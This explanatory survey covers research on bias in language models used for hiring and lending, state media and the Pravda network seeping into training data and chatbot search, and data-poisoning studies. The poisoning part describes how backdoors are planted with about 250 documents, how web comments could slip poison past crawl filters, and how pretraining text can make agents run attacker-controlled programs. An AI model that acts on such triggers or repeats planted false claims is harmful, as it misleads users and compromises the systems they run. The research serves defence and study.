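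The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six freely downloadable models, found that assertive, "agentic" language in a posting lowered the scores of female candidates. Coded language of exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates, with large effects. The audit explicitly labelled each candidate's demographic group, and this label was the main cause of the bias it found, so its results don't directly contradict those of tests that used only names.

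The largest gaps come from lending. Agarwal and colleagues created 8,373 pairs of applications from real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. One version kept the original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other replaced it with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Four small open models decided whether to approve each loan.

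Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the versions with Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of those with White neighbourhoods. The fourth, from Mistral, made nearly equal decisions but usually gave more reasons for denial in the minority version, which could leave applicants with more to fix before they apply again. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, so these results show how a model can respond when given that number, but not how often lenders supply it.

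Llama-3.1-8B was also the model that favoured Black names most strongly in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. This suggests that a model's racial bias varies with the decision, how the prompt conveys a person's race and what else the prompt contains, so no single test can measure it. Employers would need to test the model on their own tasks, with their own prompts.

### What the remedies can fix

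Suresh and Guttag describe data collection as a series of steps, which shows why a remedy can work for one bias and fail for another. A sampling step $s$ determines which people enter the dataset, and measurement steps $r$ and $t$ turn their real characteristics and outcomes into recorded inputs and labels. Collecting more data changes $s$. This improved the smile detector in the earlier example, but not the system that scored job candidates, because the new records passed through the same $r$ and $t$. Similarly, the hospital in the worked example could add a million patients and would only get a better estimate of the wrong quantity.

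Reweighting gives some examples more influence during training. In the worked example, counting every patient in B twice would not help the perfect model, since every record from B would still show $1,000 per condition. But reweighting, or sampling some groups more heavily, can counteract historical bias, for example by giving more influence to text about female engineers. The data would then no longer match the world, and the developer would have to choose what proportions to aim for.

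Relabelling worked well for the hospital algorithm because the records contained a better measure than cost. Many organisations have no better measure available. A company that scores job candidates, for example, may have only biased ratings to learn from.

Training a model not to repeat stereotypes can change its explicit statements without changing the associations it uses. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the models' descriptions of African Americans on a scale from −2 to 2. When the question mentioned race, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect suggested race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, not a significant difference. The newer hiring audits suggest that training can also change decisions, though sometimes so much that the bias reverses.

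Instructions in the prompt are easier to use but unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues told their models in one test to ignore the makeup of the neighbourhood, and in another told them that using it would be illegal. Across their tests, these instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, or vectors. They averaged these vectors over examples that signalled one race or gender and over examples that signalled another, and used the difference to find a direction $u$ associated with that attribute. They then moved each new vector $v$ to a neutral midpoint $b$ along that direction:

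$$v' = v + (b - v \cdot u)\,u$$

This reduced the gaps to under 2.5% in every case, and typically to under 1%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a model from a commercial provider usually can't apply it.

### Why removing race or gender isn't enough

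Deleting a legally protected attribute, such as race or gender, from the data does not make a model fair when other information reveals that attribute, as a person's address often does. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, call deleting the attribute "fairness through unawareness".

Suppose the hospital in the worked example deletes the group from its records but keeps the neighbourhood, and 90% of the patients in one neighbourhood belong to A while 90% in another belong to B. The best prediction is now $0.9 \times 2000 + 0.1 \times 1000 = 1900$ dollars per condition in the first neighbourhood and 1,100 dollars in the second. The gap between the neighbourhoods is 800 dollars, compared with the original gap of 1,000 dollars between the groups. Adding patients' clinics and insurance plans could restore most of the difference.

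The hospital could delete the neighbourhood too, but almost any useful fact may carry some information about the group. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from a résumé that mentioned Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Deleting the college would also remove a real qualification. Bias is also harder to notice without the protected attribute. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' race to find the bias in a program that did not use race.

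### When a group difference is real

One objection is that some differences between groups are real, and a model that ignores them will make worse predictions. Kusner and Loftus point out that men commit more violent crime than women, so demanding equal arrest rates might make no sense. In medicine, ignoring a real difference can hurt patients. Suresh and Guttag note that levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ between ethnic groups in complex ways. A single model for everyone may therefore work badly for some groups.

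The objection is right that equal predictions aren't always fair or useful, but accuracy doesn't determine what a model should predict. The hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately, so a hospital that wanted only to control spending would have had a reason to use it. But the care programme was supposed to help patients with complex health needs, so costs were the wrong target.

Even when people agree on the target, they can disagree about which errors matter. Suppose police rearrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. A risk tool labels everyone "high risk" or "low risk", and the labels are equally accurate in both groups. Police rearrest 60% of the people labeled "high risk" and 10% of those labeled "low risk". To fit the overall rates, the tool has to label 80 people "high risk" in the first group and 20 in the second. Of these, 32 people in the first group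 and 8 in the second are never rearrested. The tool therefore wrongly labels 32 of the 50 people who are not rearrested in the first group (64%), and 8 of the 80 in the second (10%).

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool discriminatory because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. No tool can meet both standards except in special cases, such as when it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. COMPAS also relied on arrests as a measure of crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so part of the apparent difference in reoffending between groups may have been a difference in policing.

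## Does propaganda on the web change what models say?

Training data includes arrest records and hospital bills, which are by-products of other work. Governments also publish text specifically to change people's minds. Much of it is free to read and copy, so software that collects web pages for training picks it up too.

### Following Chinese state media into a model

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six studies to trace this process, mostly in China. The Chinese government sends newspapers scripted articles to print. The team combined 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They call this material "state-coordinated media" and avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they oppose.

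The first study looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset with about 189 million Chinese documents. To compare two documents, the team counted every sequence of five consecutive words in each and calculated the cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times sequence $i$ occurs in each document. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. If each document has 100 different sequences, that means 20 in common. Two research assistants checked samples of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

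About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The matching share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to other pages first.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested commercial models for signs of the same text. The team gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. They had probably seen the wording in training, but the test doesn't show which pages it came from.

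Only the third study changed what a model learned. The team further trained copies of Llama 2 13b, a small open model trained on little Chinese text, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Another model then compared each copy's answers about China with the original's and picked the more pro-government one. If the extra training had no effect, it would pick the copy's answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was picked in nearly 80% of comparisons when the question was in Chinese.

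The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and scripted news adds to it. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on ordinary web pages still answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news called it a democracy. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model, because Llama 2 started with little Chinese and the scripted articles came near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence.

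The fourth study put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing each answer's original language. They found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, but in only 52.8% when the question wasn't about China. When an AI judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same difference with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

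These two experiments varied the language of the question and showed that it changes the answer. They don't show that state media are the reason, since Chinese people writing freely might also write more favorably about China than people writing in English.

The sixth study is correlational and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government compared with their answers in English. The pattern did not hold for questions in the same languages about the United States or China, so a general tendency to give more favourable answers in some languages can't fully explain it. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the study can't rule out all of those differences as causes.

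Waight and colleagues argue that state media control explains the six results better than any alternative. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in a commercial model is unknown because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without the state's text.

### State media in small languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open dataset based on web crawls. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets whose content a government controls. Their ratings of the outlets came from a database called State Media Monitor.

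| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |

The share of state media was 1.0% in Russian and only 0.2% in Chinese, because these languages have so much other text. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX, but the studies used different datasets and counted differently. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for the outlets' wording anywhere.

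Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the software that collects pages. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

The team also tested models that search state media while answering. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. When the models searched only the state media of the country whose language the question was in, their answers moved towards that country's claims. The answers diverged most when the models searched articles written in English for foreign readers. Searching the media of all the claimants made answers more consistent between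 languages.

State media also lowered the models' factual accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. But the test measured accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which is a debatable standard for who owns a disputed territory. The test also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

### The Pravda network

The Chinese government presumably wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Russia's Pravda network is the best-known case in which researchers allege deliberate influence. Its more than 150 websites publish no original reporting and instead collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, warned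 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than people. This tactic, publishing large amounts of text so that language models will learn from it or find it, became known as LLM grooming.

A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported a test of ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked each chatbot about 15 false stories from the network in three ways, which UNITED24 Media describes as innocent, leading and malign, and collected 450 answers. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously In Popular Chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real response in the rest.

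Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), most of which treated the claim as unverified or connected it with disinformation. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

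Much of the variation comes from the questions. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers to those (9%) cited one. The last five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of 160 answers (13%) cited a Pravda site. An audit of the same chatbots can therefore find a rate of zero or a much higher one, depending on its mix of questions.

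Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, not grooming. They argue that a chatbot cites Pravda when reliable outlets haven't covered the subject, and that few people would ask a question specific enough for this to happen. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunking, but outsiders can't check how it decided which answers belonged there.

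Their own evidence is also limited. Asking the same 13 questions many times shows how consistent the chatbots are, but it doesn't make the questions more representative. And 28 of the 34 links came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

### Later audits

Four later audits help to explain the disagreement. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots in five languages and counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions with little or no mainstream coverage. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots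 Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated its questions automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories, 450 answers | Repeats the story | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 416 answers | Supports the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Four chatbots, five languages | Cites a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
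| Demos, in InternetUA | 3,000 answers | Supports or amplifies the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | 128 answers from each of two models | Repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects how often chatbots cite Russian sources. The Insider reports that in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, chatbots cited them in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to manipulative ones.

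The GDI result is less extreme than it looks because it includes answers that repeated a claim and then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. That is about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's, still far above the rate in Greene and Shapiro's audit. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

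Together, the audits suggest that chatbots usually respond well to widely known Russian claims but often fail on obscure ones. Greene and Shapiro have the best evidence for questions about Ukraine in general. Their average could still hide serious failures on a few subjects, and only the AI companies can measure how often people ask about those subjects.

### Training or live search?

Grooming could work through training or through live search, and the audits mostly measure their combined effect. A link to a Pravda page is a sign that the chatbot found it in a search. A claim from last month, such as the one about Volnoye, also probably came from a search, because training takes time. In Waight and colleagues' third study, the influence came entirely through training, and the model cited no source that a user could check.

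Influence can also spread further through training than through retrieval. A retrieved page affects only answers to questions that match it, whereas training on scripted news changed answers to many questions about China, some in other languages. A low rate of Pravda links therefore doesn't rule out an influence through training. Researchers could test for one by asking the same questions with search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the network's articles appeared. In backdoor experiments, researchers plant text themselves to study how much an attacker would need.

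Planted text has the least competition where little else exists, so it is doubtful that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, although Alyukov and colleagues expected it to. Grooming through either route could therefore produce the pattern they attribute to data voids, which explain why a false page reaches the chatbot but not why somebody published it.

### What the evidence shows about intent

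These audits can't establish the network's purpose, so the case for deliberate interference rests on how the network behaves. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder cites data showing that one of its sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The speech shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the people who run the network had adopted it.

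The network may still be aimed at people, even though few visit its sites directly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that some Wikipedia articles, and some notes that users attach to posts on X, cite those sites. Alyukov and colleagues add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. They also note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. It is plausible but unproven that the network is deliberately trying to influence AI models.

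### Filtering state media

Developers can leave state media out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, in every language. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Russian law punishes opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and suppresses favourable speech about LGBT people, so they argue that Russian text on these subjects is one-sided.

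Removing known websites misses much of the propaganda. In the Chinese data, 88% of the matching documents came from outside known government and news sites, so a list of those sites would have missed them. The Pravda network also keeps adding new addresses. GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude's search results. The blocked sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim showed no clear change (10 without the list and 13 with it). The test was small, but the result makes sense if other pages repeat the claim.

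A filter also can't restore what censorship removed, and in small languages it may leave a model with noticeably less to learn from. For example, removing controlled outlets from the Uyghur data would delete about 10% of the pages.

The political objection is that somebody has to decide which governments' views to remove. The TildeOpen developers call their compliance with sanctions a legal obligation and not "an editorial choice". That applies to the list of sanctioned websites, but they chose to use the topic filter themselves. They say they apply it only to Russian because the other languages in their data come from places where people can express a range of views. That is harder to defend for Hungarian and Turkish, which the model also covers. In Li and colleagues' dataset, all of Hungary's state media pages and more than 90% of Turkey's count as controlled, although private outlets in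 both countries may publish other views.

Using an outside database doesn't avoid the problem. In 2025 State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. A developer who removed every outlet rated controlled would have kept Voice of America in 2024 and deleted it a year later, including articles from its independent years. The rule would also delete Al Jazeera.

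This is a good reason for developers to publish their filtering rules and test the effects. The TildeOpen developers explain their rules but have not tested the model for political bias, and they acknowledge that strict filtering of Russian forums may lose cultural nuance. It does not justify using the web unfiltered, because governments and publishers have already shaped what is there. Independent outlets increasingly block crawlers or charge readers, while state outlets usually do neither. A developer who wants a better balance may have to pay for independent journalism as well as remove state media.

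## How much poisoned training data does an attacker need, and can it get in?

A propaganda network can publish millions of articles without knowing whether any of them changed a model. Researchers who study data poisoning have more control, because they write the harmful text themselves and compare a model trained with it to one trained without it.

Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse overall, while targeted poisoning changes its response to something specific, such as a question about drug D and alcohol. A backdoor, like the one that made a classifier misread stop signs that had a sticker on them, has no visible effect until its trigger appears. In a language model, the trigger can be a particular phrase.

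Ordinary tests are likely to expose an indiscriminate attack but not a backdoor. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that a model with a backdoor has normal overall accuracy because clean test data don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a tester who tries a million will almost certainly miss it.

### Early estimates

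Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could get harmful material into well-known datasets. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and developers download the pictures themselves. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Han and colleagues report that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 images.

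Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, so a false edit made just before a snapshot can end up in the training data even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could have changed 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a snapshot.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four attacks that poison 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them into chatbots on clean data.

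| Attack | Trigger? | Result in the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Worked on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat a private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a product or state a false fact | No | Answers moved towards the attacker's choice |

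The last attack most resembles the false sentence about drug D, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

These results made large models look hard to poison. To poison 0.1% of the training data, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the dataset, and developers keep training on more data.

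### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for backdoors the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times.

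Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team measured the effect with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably worse.

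The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, so clean text never directly contradicts what the model learns about it. Much more clean text contradicts a false claim about a well-known subject, so the figure of 250 documents may not apply to such claims.

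The team got similar results with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

The same was true of fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. With the German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The team summarised the GPT-3.5-turbo results with the formula

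$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{k}}, \qquad b \approx 0.9$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, raising $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the $k$ needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Other formulas might fit the same results, so this one is a summary of the experiments and not a law.

Further clean training can weaken a backdoor. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

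Training against the specific behaviour worked faster still. Fifty to 100 German questions with English answers made the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo much weaker, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the pretrained model. But these examples directly countered the behaviour the attacker had chosen, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

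The gibberish backdoor is fairly harmless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could use one to protect their work, by putting the trigger on their pages so that chatbots can't use the text. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Researchers can test a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests only after the model has learned to refuse them. Souly and colleagues did not turn their 72 models into chatbots, and the largest was far smaller than today's biggest models. Their experiment shows that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not that 250 documents can make a commercial chatbot dangerous.

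### What theory says about the count

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 bear on this result, but neither derives a constant count. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. An attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class of examples and gives them the wrong label. A stronger trigger changes the input more and is easier to notice. When $\pi$ is small, the strength needed for a given success rate is

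$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

The first formula is for a model with fixed features, and the second is for one that learns its own, as modern neural networks do. With a hundredth as much poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong for the first model but only about three times as strong for the second. Learning features makes a network more capable but also easier to attack with little poison.

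Seddik and Seddik call this consistent with the large experiments, and it helps explain why small fractions can work. But both formulas depend on the fraction of data that is poisoned. If the dataset doubles in size and the trigger stays the same, they imply that the attacker needs twice as many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number was enough, so something else must help explain why the number needed doesn't grow with the dataset.

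Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, address indiscriminate damage. They trained language models with different fractions $\varepsilon$ of poisoned data and measured $\Delta$, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. They prove that in a smooth model near its best clean solution, $a$ should generally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers. They suggest that rare but informative examples in the data, or directions in which the model learns very slowly, could produce such exponents.

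Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their theory can't explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to create one stays nearly constant. Together with Souly and colleagues' result, though, it suggests that backdoors could become harder to notice as datasets grow. The same 250 documents would make up a smaller fraction of the data and do less general damage, while the backdoor would work about as well. This is tentative because Halder and colleagues used larger fractions of poisoned data than most attack research does, and they warn that the pattern may change when the fraction is very small.

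### Getting a comment into the data

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the software that collects and cleans web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments, which let people add text to pages they don't own. They multiplied three probabilities:

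$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments, so an attacker might be able to comment on those pages.

The second is the chance that a comment survives text extraction, which turns a page's code into plain text. Graf and colleagues tested this on saved copies of pages, not live websites. They replaced comments with question-and-answer pairs that averaged 37.5 words, and 71.9% of the pairs survived.

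The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed general rules about things like length and repetition, 40.4% passed the check for English, and 47.1% passed a quality check. Multiplying these gives a 5.5% chance of passing all three. Pages with their original comments had a similar chance, 7.2%, so the filters seem to reject pages mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison.

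The overall chance is about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final data, an attacker would therefore have to try about

$$\frac{250}{0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. Most of these have no comments, so the attacker would actually post only about 6,300 times. That is well within the reach of automated software. But in another count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to try roughly 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

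Even this probably makes the attack look too easy. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50 tokens. 250 short comments, each surrounded by other text, may not have the same effect as 250 whole documents. Some websites would also block or delete the comments, which the simulation did not account for. But an attacker could do better by choosing pages likely to pass the filters.

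Wikipedia may now be a smaller target than it was in the older dataset that Zhang and colleagues used. It made up 4.3% of that dataset, and they estimated that an attacker could poison 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of documents, though the two shares may not use the same unit. Either way, comments clearly give an attacker access to a much wider range of pages than Wikipedia does.

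Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they proved to be a poor way to get text into training data. Most are absent from the page's original code because a browser has to run a script to fetch them, which Common Crawl doesn't do. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's data, but 93% were empty and none contained a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents the main page can't read, and the little text that reached the page came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

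### How much survives instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would change a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions and conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models preferred the favoured company when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

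| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining left a similar bias in models of every size, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The poison in these tests was written as dialogue between a user and an assistant, a format a filter could easily recognise. When the team removed the speaker labels to make the dialogue look more natural, the two largest models had almost no bias left after instruction tuning.

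A hundredth as much poison, 0.001%, still produced an increase of 11.2 points in the largest model before instruction tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. That was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. By the inclusion estimate, an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many comments into the data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 190,000 attempts would be enough to change a chatbot's opinion of a company.

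### Harmful actions by agents

Until recently, studies of poisoned pretraining looked at the text models write. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can also affect an agent's actions. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker controls. Since the attacker could change that program at any time, one backdoor could serve many purposes.

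The team compared two kinds of trigger. One was an unusual string, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after training.

They also wrote the poison in two ways. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. Others, such as technical notes and forum answers, stated that the command belonged with the trigger. With 0.1% poisoned data, these plain statements worked much better than the conversations. They produced the following success rates after all the clean training.

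| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Each figure is the share of requests for which the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. The chance on any one attempt can be much lower. For example, an 8% chance on each attempt would give a success rate of about 93% over 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored similarly to clean models on ordinary tasks.

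In the largest model, sample conversations reached only 3.2% with ordinary text as the trigger and 0% with the unusual string. The team suggests that plain statements teach the model something it treats as fact, while conversations teach it a way of responding that later training can overwrite. If so, looking for suspicious conversations in the data would miss the plain statements, which are more dangerous.

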